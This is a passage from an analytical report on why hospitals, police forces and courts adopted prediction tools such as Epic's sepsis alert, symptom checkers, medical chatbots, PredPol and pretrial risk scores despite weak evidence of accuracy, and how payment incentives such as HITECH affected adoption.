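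*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint of June 2026, found a different weakness. Most researchers use only each patient's highest score of the stay, and by that measure the second version had an AUC of 0.86. The AUC was 0.62 when each prediction was judged at the time the software made it, which is closer to what a nurse faces. There were about six false alerts for each true one.

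### Whether the bad result slowed the model's use

Epic has given out figures on use at three points.

| Date | Users of the original model | Users of the second version |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 170 | not yet released |
| May 2025 | 125 | 78 |
| August 2025 | more than 100 | 95 (731 hospitals) |

The number of organisations with some version of the model appears to have grown after the bad result, from 170 to around 200. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts customers and the later ones count health care organisations. But use did not collapse, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original model four years after Michigan published its results and nearly three years after Epic released a better one.

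The same figures do show a slowdown. The model gained 170 customers in its first three years, but the total for both versions rose by only about 30 over the next four. Bad publicity could have caused this, but so could saturation. Epic can sell the model only to hospitals that use its records software, and Griliches' S-shaped curves also flatten near their ceiling. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many hospitals considered the model after 2021 and decided against it.

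Michigan knew about the problem before anyone else. The university paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the complaints matched a real surge. In the first weeks of the pandemic, the number of patients in those hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses notice the number of alerts on a shift, which may be why their complaints led to a pause within weeks. Yet Michigan later went back to the original model and didn't replace it until November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers reported the cases it missed. It then switched to Epic's new version rather than a competitor's product.

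Hospitals had some reason to keep the original. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran an emergency department trial in which some staff could see the alerts and others gave usual care. MetroHealth announced that patients whose staff saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. This is limited evidence from one place, but the trial measured patients' outcomes, which none of the accuracy studies did. Another hospital reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after it introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues consider that result open to serious bias because the researchers identified cases from billing codes, and staff paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded milder cases.

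Some hospitals also tested the model before they relied on it. Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, spent six months checking the original version on its own patients and found that it performed about as well as Epic had reported, according to *Alert to Action*. A careful hospital could therefore reasonably have adopted the model, although Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them locally.

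The clearest effect of the bad results was on the product. Epic released a second version 17 months after Michigan's study that addressed the main complaints about the first, and at least some hospitals moved to it. Epic may already have been working on it, so the new version can't be credited entirely to the study. Hospitals could mostly keep using the tool while they waited for the fix, which doesn't fit the idea that a tool has to be good before anyone uses it.

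Wong and colleagues acknowledge that three rival sepsis models, COMPOSER, Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, have generally had better reported accuracy than even the second version of Epic's. Yet Dutta and colleagues describe Epic's as perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care. The rivals' figures come from different hospitals with different patients, so the ranking is uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, accuracy has mattered less than Epic's model being built into software that hospitals already have. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026) makes a similar point in its headline. It calls the original model a technical flop that doctors tuned out or hospitals turned off, though it doesn't give the number of hospitals that turned it off.

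Bayesian Health, one of the newer competitors, announced in May 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared its sepsis monitor (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). If hospitals start switching from Epic's model to this one, that will be some evidence that proof of quality influences what they buy, though the clearance may also matter to them for legal reasons.

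### Symptom checkers

A symptom checker is a website or app that asks about symptoms and gives a list of possible diagnoses, advice on how urgently to seek care (triage), or both. Patients can decide to use one without a hospital or agency choosing it for them. According to *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (Fraser, Cohan and colleagues, 2022), tens of millions of people use one each year, but there is little evidence on how accurate the apps are when patients with urgent conditions use them.

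People who use a symptom checker bear a share of the losses close to 1, so the rule for one buyer suggests that they should be careful. But most checkers that researchers have tested are free, and their errors are hard to spot. Someone who follows bad advice to stay at home and gets better anyway never learns that the advice was bad. Symptom checkers are therefore a fairly clean case of hidden errors, because users don't pass the harm on to others.

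In 2015 Hannah Semigran and colleagues published the first large test of symptom checkers. They entered 45 standard patient cases into 23 checkers. A third of the cases were emergencies, a third needed a doctor but not urgently, and a third could be treated at home. The right diagnosis came first in 34% of evaluations and in the top 20 in 58%, according to *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers*. Triage advice was right 57% of the time, including 80% for emergencies and 55% for less urgent cases that still needed a doctor. Accuracy ranged across checkers from 5% to 50% for diagnosis and from 33% to 78% for triage.

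The same researchers later gave doctors a similar set of cases. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that the doctors put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the checkers. But few people choose between an app and a free, immediate consultation. Many would otherwise search the web, ask a relative or wait, and Semigran's test doesn't show how the apps compare with those alternatives.

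Later work found much the same. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies of 48 checkers. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 19% to 38% of cases and gave the right triage advice in 49% to 90%. The diagnostic accuracy of WebMD's checker, the one tested most often, ranged from 3% on one group of patients with hepatitis C to 53% on a set of invented Australian cases. Half the studies used invented cases, and six of the ten had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a study of 12 checkers in which 51% of triage decisions were right. It also cites a study in which a digital tool in a hospital emergency department spotted severe cases more often than nurses did but sent more people to urgent care unnecessarily.

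*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* describes a repeat of Semigran's test, five years on, with 22 apps and the same 45 cases. On average, the apps were about as good at triage as before. If users left inaccurate apps, the average should have improved between 2015 and 2020, because the worst apps would have lost their users and the others would have had a reason to get better. This is only weak evidence about users, since the researchers had no figures on which apps gained or lost them, but it gives no sign that quality decided which apps survived.

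The apps' makers also take little of the risk. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* tested in 2024 how well eight checkers recognise heart attacks. The terms of use for all eight said they were not meant to give "medical diagnosis, advice, or treatment", but the makers of at least five had registered them in Britain as medical devices, in the lowest risk class.

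### Babylon Health

Unlike most symptom checkers, the one made by Babylon Health, a London company, had the backing of a national health service. In 2017 the National Health Service tested Babylon's technology as a digital version of NHS 111, its phone line for urgent but not life-threatening problems. Wallace and colleagues cite over 15,500 downloads and 9,700 triages that year. Babylon also launched GP at Hand, which let patients register with a London practice and see a doctor by video. More than 100,000 people eventually signed up.

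In June 2018 Babylon announced that its software had scored 81% in a test the company ran itself, using questions like those in the exam that British GPs must pass. The average pass mark for that exam was 72%. Later that year, in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* in *The Lancet*, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong wrote that they saw no convincing evidence that the system was better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might be much worse. The press reported alleged errors, such as mistaking heart attacks for panic attacks. In a 2020 test on 200 primary care cases, eight apps, including Babylon's, put the right diagnosis first between 18% and 48% of the time.

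Babylon kept growing despite this. By 2021 it reportedly covered 4.3 million people worldwide, and it went public that year at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. It collapsed in August 2023, when its American business shut down and another company, eMed, bought the British one out of administration. It failed because it had lost a great deal of money on American contracts that paid it a fixed amount per patient to cover the cost of their care, not because patients or health services had found the software inaccurate. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that bad performance eventually ends a tool's use, and it came five years after the critics' objections became public.

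### Chatbots

Chatbots built on language models have since taken over much of what symptom checkers did, and many more people use them. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The figure is the company's own and includes questions about diet and exercise, but it is far above the tens of millions who use symptom checkers in a year.

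Chatbots know much more medicine than the apps did. The difficulty is getting that knowledge to the person who needs it. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues tested how well chatbots do this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave each of 1,298 British adults one of ten medical scenarios that doctors had written, and asked what condition the person in it might have and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

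When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition. Transcripts showed people leaving out important symptoms and failing to pick out the right condition when the chatbot had mentioned it.

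Two objections to the symptom checker studies don't apply to this design, because real people typed the questions and the researchers compared chatbots with what those people would otherwise have done. However, participants were imagining an illness and might have described real symptoms of their own better.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health shortly after its launch. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as whether a relative played down the symptoms, to get 960 answers. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But across all the cases doctors considered emergencies, its advice wasn't urgent enough 52% of the time. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the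 blood, to see a doctor within a day or two. The test didn't use real conversations, and some cases were close to the line between urgent and less urgent.

The 52% can't be applied to all 230 million users, because most health questions aren't about emergencies, and nobody has published a count of how many are. Still, use reached this scale before independent researchers had tested the product. Most people also never decided to adopt a medical tool. They already had ChatGPT for work or homework, and asking it about a rash cost them nothing. Hospitals that got Epic's alert with their records software were in a similar position. In both cases, the original decision to get the software had little to do with medical accuracy.

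Companies may also have replaced a product by the time an accuracy study of it appears. Bean's participants used three 2024 models from OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, and all three companies had released newer ones before the paper came out in *Nature Medicine*. Newer models probably know more medicine, but the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. Most of the loss in accuracy came in the conversation, so a model with more medical knowledge could score higher on the written cases and still leave patients no better off.

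## Field evaluations of predictive policing and pretrial risk scores

Most studies of sepsis alerts and symptom checkers counted mistakes. In police forces and courts, researchers have also studied whether crime, jailing or reoffending changed once people started using the software, and in a few cases they assigned it at random. The dates of these studies show whether forces and courts waited for the results before adopting the software.

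### Forecasting where crime will happen

Predictive policing uses software to estimate where crimes will happen, or who will be involved in them, so that police can act beforehand. The best-known product is PredPol, whose maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), PredPol sent American police more than 5.9 million predictions between 2018 and 2021, and more than one in 33 US residents lived in areas where its predictions could have directed patrols.

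PredPol divides a city into boxes about 150 metres square and lists the boxes where it expects the most crime during the next shift. Officers visit them when they have no calls to answer. The model comes from earthquake science, where one quake raises the chance of aftershocks. In Mohler, Short and colleagues' *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), the expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

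λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μₙ is the box's long-run crime rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days. The sum runs over the earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the rate by θω at first, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Suppose a box normally has one burglary every 100 days, so that μ is 0.01 a day, and take invented values of 0.2 for θ and 0.1 a day for ω. A burglary lifts the expected rate to 0.03 a day, and a week later it is back down to about 0.02.

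Police analysts already draw hot-spot maps, which mark places with many recent crimes, so a force needs to know whether the forecasts beat those maps, not just chance.

### The Los Angeles and Kent trials

Mohler and colleagues made that comparison in Los Angeles and in Kent, in south-east England. The software and a crime analyst each picked 20 boxes per shift, and the researchers counted how many of the crimes that followed fell inside them. The figures below for each map come from days when officers didn't have that map, so patrols couldn't have scared off the crimes it predicted.

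| Police division | Crimes in the software's boxes | Crimes in the analyst's boxes | Crimes expected in random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts, without the hours they spent each day studying maps and reports. But at least nine in ten crimes happened outside the areas it flagged.

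Mohler and colleagues tested the software's effect on crime only in Los Angeles. On 510 division-days between November 2011 and January 2013, a random draw decided whether officers in one of three divisions got the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. The researchers estimated that 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes marked on the software's maps prevented about one crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% fewer than if officers had not patrolled the boxes.

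The 7.4% became the main evidence that PredPol works, but it isn't a comparison of the software with the analyst. The estimate for the analyst's maps was about half as large and not statistically significant. The two estimates differ by 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.67, so the difference is not statistically significant either. The raw crime counts were also nearly equal. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on the 62 days with the software's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's.

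The 7.4% also depends on how long officers spent in the boxes, which the trial did not randomize. Officers went there when they were free, and they have less free time on high-crime days, so days with little patrol would tend to have more crime even if patrols did nothing. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board, as the paper discloses.

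### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Researchers with no stake in the software ran two other trials. RAND, an American research institute, reported one in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) and called it the first published randomised trial of predictive policing. The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, had built their own model to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in the next month in each 400-by-400-foot cell of a grid. Their maps coloured a cell orange at 40% and red at 60%. In 2012, three districts used these maps to direct overtime patrols, while three similar districts sent theirs to places where crimes had already clustered.

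RAND's evaluators found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with the forecasts. But with only six districts and low, erratic crime counts, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The police also didn't carry out the plan. The monthly meetings to agree on a strategy never took place, and the hours officers put in fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, when effort was high, property crime in two of the three districts fell by 35% relative to their controls, but the improvement didn't last. The evaluators couldn't tell whether the tactics, the effort or something else had caused the early drop.

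RAND also suggested that the model may not have given officers much more information than an ordinary crime map, noting that the predicted hot spots barely changed from month to month. The districts with forecasts did spend $13,000 to $20,000 (6% to 10%) less than the control districts. That saving may be the trial's best evidence for the tool, though it assumes that the two groups would have spent the same without the forecasts.

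In Philadelphia, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions. Some districts told officers about the predicted areas at roll call, some sent a dedicated marked car to those areas, some sent an unmarked car, and the rest carried on as usual. The researchers tested property crime for three months and violent crime for another three. Marked cars were associated with a drop of about 31% in expected property crime in the predicted areas, but the counts were too small for statistical confidence. Ratcliffe concluded that marked cars appeared to reduce some property crime, and that unmarked cars and the efforts against violent crime had not been shown to work.

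The US Justice Department's summary, CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (Pa.) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, is harsher. It concludes that on balance the experiment did not have its intended effects, and notes that violent crime rose in the roll-call districts relative to the controls. Even the good result for marked cars isn't clearly due to the software, because the control districts had neither the forecasts nor the dedicated cars. Marked cars sent to hot spots chosen by an analyst might have done just as well.

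The software in Philadelphia was HunchLab, made by a local company called Azavea. ShotSpotter, which sells gunshot detectors, bought HunchLab in 2018. Like police forces, it did not wait for the trial's main results, which appeared in 2020.

### Plainfield

The most quoted figure on predictive policing comes from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) compared 23,631 of Geolitica's predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the right type, place and shift, a success rate below half a percent.

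This figure makes the software look worse than it was. There were only 336 reported crimes of the types it predicted, so even if each had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4%. The share of crimes that the software predicted is the figure comparable to the Los Angeles and Kent results. According to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), it predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, a slightly higher share than in Maidstone.

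But the boxes covered 0.11% of the land in Maidstone and as much as 6% of Plainfield at any one time. Plainfield is about six square miles, and the software made about 80 predictions a day there, each lasting most of a 12-hour shift. The reporters also enlarged the boxes slightly to allow for errors in addresses. Catching 10% of crimes this way is not much better than chance. The test also covered only reported crimes, in one small city that the company might have considered a poor fit. When officers in Elgin, Illinois, doubted its predictions, the company warned their department that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

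Plainfield's officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said even these visits were coincidences. Captain David Guarino told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," and said this was why the department got rid of the software. It had cost $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a renewal, much less than an officer's salary.

### Chicago's list of people

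The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, or "heat list", ranked residents, rather than places, by their estimated chance of being the shooter or victim in a shooting. In a 2013 pilot, police commanders received the names of the 426 highest-ranked people and were meant to intervene before a shooting happened. The list was not randomly assigned, so *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) matched the people on it with similar people who were not.

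People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or a homicide than the comparison group, and the city's homicide trend didn't change. People on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because officers used it to look for suspects. Commanders received little guidance on what to do with the names, so the study tests a weak intervention as much as the predictions. CEBCP's *Individuals*, an entry in a university database of policing research, rates the study as rigorous and its result as no evidence of effect.

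By the time these results came out, the police had greatly expanded the list. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had a score high enough to attract police attention, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. The department responded to the study by saying it had since replaced the version RAND tested. If so, each evaluation would describe a model no longer in use, and the police could keep adopting new versions before anyone had tested them. The department retired the list in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general criticised the reliability of the scores, the quality of the training, and the use of arrests that had never led to a conviction.

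### Why forces kept or dropped the software

| Force and tool | Began | First results | Ended | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, PredPol | 2011 | 2015 | April 2020 | Budget crisis in the pandemic |
| Kent, PredPol | 2013 | 2015 | March 2018 | New approach to policing |
| Plainfield, PredPol | 2018 | 2023 | Before the 2023 results | Officers rarely used it |
| Chicago, heat list | 2012 | 2016 | November 2019 | Unreliable scores, among other faults |

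In all four places, the police started using the tool before anyone had published results on it. However, the Los Angeles department ran the trial while introducing the software in its first divisions, and the favourable results could reasonably have encouraged it to continue. By 2019 the software was available to the whole department.

In March 2019 the Los Angeles Office of the Inspector General reviewed the software and couldn't determine whether it reduced crime, because the records were too poor. One system recorded 3,877 hours of patrol in predicted boxes in the Devonshire area in a year, while the company's system recorded 901. The two boxes where officers spent the most time in January 2019 contained police buildings. About 74% of visits that month lasted less than a minute, so officers may often have just been driving past. Officers relied little on the predictions, which limited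 both the good and the harm the predictions could do.

At a public meeting about the review, a police commissioner asked why the department shouldn't pause these tools until it had evaluated them. Police chief Michel Moore answered that giving up PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage, Courthouse News reported. So the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to stop using the software, although it had been in use for over seven years.

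The department dropped it 13 months later. BuzzFeed News quotes a memo in which Moore blamed the budget crisis, while the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had organised 450 academics against the software, credited its own campaign. Price may have mattered most. The inspector general had reported that the department got PredPol free, but Moore now projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Under the rule for one buyer, a tool with no demonstrable benefit can survive as long as its cost, C, is close to zero, but it is an obvious thing to cut once it has a price. Weak performance therefore probably contributed to the decision, even though Moore didn't mention it in the memo.

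Kent's police paid £100,000 a year for PredPol's software, KentOnline reported, and did not renew the contract. PredPol's chief executive called Kent a "customer on pause". BBC News' *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software* reports that a senior officer said the software had a good record of predicting where crimes would happen, but that it was harder to show that the force had reduced crime with that information. The Los Angeles trial likewise gives stronger evidence that the forecasts were accurate than that they reduced crime.

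These cases give the weak form of the assumption some support. Where officers found the predictions useless, they ignored them, and the force eventually stopped paying. But this took about five years in Kent and more than eight in Los Angeles, and the company could keep selling to other forces in the meantime. No force cited a published trial as a reason for stopping.

### What police use now

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. By then it was selling a wider platform for managing patrols, and only the most expensive of the three packages it offered police in San Ramon, California, included automated daily predictions. San Ramon bought the cheapest. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software. It told The Markup that it hadn't bought the crime prediction code, but its patrol software grew out of HunchLab, another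 forecasting tool, so forecasting continued after the best-known brand closed.

In Britain, Amnesty International reported in 2025 that 32 police forces had used software to predict where crime would happen and 11 had used it to predict who would commit it. That August, the government announced a map for England and Wales that would use AI to forecast crime by 2030, with £4 million for the first prototypes. Avon and Somerset Police built a large set of models that score people's risk. At least two were quietly abandoned after staff at Bristol City Council decided they could no longer trust them, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*. As in Plainfield, the people who rejected the models were the ones who had to act on them, but their rejection did not stop the government from planning a national system.

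### What a pretrial risk score does

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or court official decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. They can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or require money bail. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail even if they are unlikely to flee or commit a crime. A pretrial risk score uses records of past cases to estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

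The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is among the most widely used pretrial risk scores. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, introduced it in 2013. It uses nine facts from official records, such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and missed court dates. It separately rates the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violence. Local officials decide how to respond to each score. A defendant with the same scores might get text-message reminders in one county and weekly check-ins in another, so a court's results depend on these responses as well as on the accuracy of the scores.

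COMPAS, a commercial product from the company now called Equivant, draws on 137 pieces of information. Courts have used it in sentencing and supervision as well as before trial.

### How accurate the scores are

A study of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Kentucky found AUCs of about 0.64 to 0.66, close to the 0.63 that a University of Michigan study found for Epic's first sepsis alert. Epic had reported a much higher figure for its alert, whereas the PSA's modest accuracy was public, so courts could take it into account.

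In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS on 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They recruited 400 people online, gave them short descriptions of the defendants and asked who would be arrested again within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and the majority vote of each group of 20 was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which is strong evidence that COMPAS's other inputs added very little to its accuracy.

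Dressel and Farid's study is weaker evidence about judges, because participants were told after each case whether they had been right, which rarely happens in court, and were given only a few relevant facts. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got similar results under the same conditions. Without the feedback, or with more information about each defendant, people generally did worse than the algorithms.

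Comparing a score with judges is harder still, because nobody observes whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, worked around this in New York City by using the fact that some judges release more people than others. They estimated that a machine learning model could cut crime (including missed court dates) by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. No court was using the model, so these estimates are of what a good score could achieve if judges followed it, which they often don't.

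### What judges do with a score

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases from before and after the change. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail, but only 29% were. Releases rose slightly before judges returned to their old habits, and missed court dates and new arrests also rose slightly. Because the law did more than introduce the score, the study can't isolate the score's effect.

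Virginia's courts use a sentencing tool to identify people convicted of drug and property offences who are unlikely to reoffend and could safely avoid prison. The state began piloting it in 1997 and adopted it statewide in 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2019), found that judges responded to the scores, giving shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably overall.

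One reason is that judges went easier on young defendants than the scores recommended. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool rates them as risky, but many judges also think they deserve less blame. A judge who ignores the score for that reason hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But a more accurate score wouldn't change the decision, so better predictions may not produce better outcomes.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers from Harvard ran a randomised trial of the PSA. From 2017, the judge saw the PSA's report only in even-numbered cases. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 first arrests and found that the report had little effect on the judge's decisions overall. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues), found that the PSA's recommendations didn't significantly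 improve the judge's decisions, and that the PSA alone would generally have made worse decisions than the judge alone.

That last result seems to contradict the New York one, but the tools differ. The New York model learned complicated patterns from hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the PSA adds up points for nine facts. Judges also differ. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges in one large city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. A modest score can therefore improve on most judges and still make some of them worse. A court choosing between a score and an ordinary judge with two minutes per case can reasonably buy the score, so the spread of these scores is poor evidence that courts will adopt tools however badly they perform.

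### Why courts adopted the scores, and why some gave them up

Courts adopted these scores mainly to reform bail. Judges who stop relying on money need another basis for deciding whom to release, and the scores gave lawmakers one to offer. New Jersey almost abolished money bail in January 2017 and introduced the PSA statewide at the same time. Its pretrial jail population fell by 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. The new rules on release probably caused most of that decline, since the Dane County trial suggests that the score by itself changes little.

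It also helped that the foundation gave the PSA away, so a county could use a score without paying for a licence or hiring statisticians to build its own. Arizona, Kentucky and New Jersey used it statewide. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for the scores for years, estimated in 2017 that a quarter of Americans lived somewhere that used a validated pretrial tool, up from a tenth four years earlier. Dane County's randomised trial had only just begun, so courts had accuracy figures but nobody yet knew whether the PSA improved decisions.

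In February 2020 the institute reversed its position and said that the tools could no longer be part of the solution. Its main objection was about race. Police have arrested Black Americans at higher rates for many offences, so a score built on arrests and convictions carries those differences into the judge's decision. The institute did not claim that the scores had become less accurate. Both the data and the objection already existed when it was recommending the tools, but campaigners had since come to give fairness more weight, after several years of public criticism of COMPAS and similar tools.

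Many California courts kept using risk scores by choice after voters rejected a law that would have required them statewide. The state passed the law in 2018 to replace money bail with risk scores. The bail industry, which would have lost its business, collected enough signatures to force a referendum. Some civil rights groups also opposed the law because they distrusted the scores, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected it, so money bail stayed. But the state had already set aside $75 million in 2019 for pilot programmes in which county courts used risk scores, and the referendum did not stop them.

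## What payment did to adoption: health records and computer-aided mammography

Under the rule for one buyer, an outside payment can outweigh the losses the buyer expects from a tool's mistakes. Two changes in American payment rules come closest to testing this. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals money for installing electronic health records, and some hospitals couldn't claim it, so researchers can compare the two groups. In 2001 Medicare began paying extra when software helped a radiologist read a mammogram. That change has no comparison group, but there is much better evidence on how well the software worked.

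### Hospitals that could and couldn't be paid

When adoption rises after a government starts paying for something, it might have risen anyway. A difference-in-differences comparison tries to account for this by also following a group that the payment didn't reach. Researchers measure how much adoption changed in each group over the same years, then subtract the change in that group from the change in the group the payment did reach. The result estimates the effect of the payment, assuming both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

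The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 suits this method because short-term acute care hospitals could claim its hospital payments and others, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, couldn't. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones, using the American Hospital Association's annual survey of the heads of US hospitals. The table shows the average yearly rise, in percentage points, in the share of hospitals with electronic records.

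| | 2008–10 | 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

Subtracting 3.2 from 11.0 gives an effect of 7.8 points a year; the published figure is 7.9. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the law's effect would have appeared to be 11 points a year.

Adler-Milstein and Jha wanted a control group because they granted that many hospitals might have adopted records without the policy. According to AJMC's *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals* (2017), they thought records were probably already in hospitals' long-term plans and that the money made hospitals give them priority. Without the 7.9 points, eligible hospitals would still have gained about 6 points a year, roughly twice their earlier pace. That doesn't support the claim in Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal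 to hospital EHR adoption* that adoption would not have occurred without the payments.

By a rough calculation, the payments may have brought adoption forward by around six years. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* reports that adoption among non-federal acute care hospitals rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015. This count leaves out the Veterans Affairs hospitals, which had built their own system. At 3.2 points a year, the share would have been about 16% in 2010, and adding 6.3 points a year from there gives 47% in 2015. Extending the 2008–10 trend along one of Griliches' S-shaped curves, with a ceiling of 100%, gives a similar 45% in 2015 and reaches 84% only in about 2021. The S-curve estimate rests on two years of data and could easily be off by a few years in either direction.

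The comparison may overstate the law's effect, because the ineligible hospitals had barely started before 2011 and may have been less ready to speed up than the others, regardless of payment. It may also understate the effect, because the law enlarged the market for records software, and some ineligible hospitals may have bought systems that vendors would not otherwise have offered them. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to believe payment had no effect. The American Hospital Association (2017) quotes the study as attributing the recent gains "specifically to HITECH".

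### How good the records were

The products on sale didn't suddenly improve when the payments began, so better performance can't explain most of the jump in adoption. It is less clear whether the products were bad.

Researchers had reported dangers several years before the law. In 2005 Ross Koppel and colleagues found that the order-entry system doctors used to prescribe drugs at one teaching hospital made 22 kinds of medication error easier to commit. The same year, Yong Han and colleagues reported that the death rate among children transferred to a Pittsburgh children's hospital from other hospitals rose from 2.8% to 6.6% after it introduced order entry. The study compared one hospital with itself over 18 months, and the hospital changed several working routines at the same time, so the software alone may not be to blame. Later, Edward Melnick and colleagues asked American doctors to rate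 their electronic health record systems on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 46, compared with about 68 for a typical product.

*Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* (2020) describes fairly strong evidence that electronic records improve safety, although most of those studies compared hospitals with full systems to hospitals with little or nothing. Research on patient satisfaction was contradictory, and hospitals that qualified for the payments did not spend less per patient or earn higher margins.

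The effect of electronic records on a hospital's costs depended on its location. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012) followed thousands of hospitals from 1996 to 2009. Costs rose at first after adoption. They fell after about three years in places where skilled computing staff were easy to find, but elsewhere they were still higher after six. The software was therefore not a good purchase for every hospital, and one that waited before 2009 may have judged its own situation correctly.

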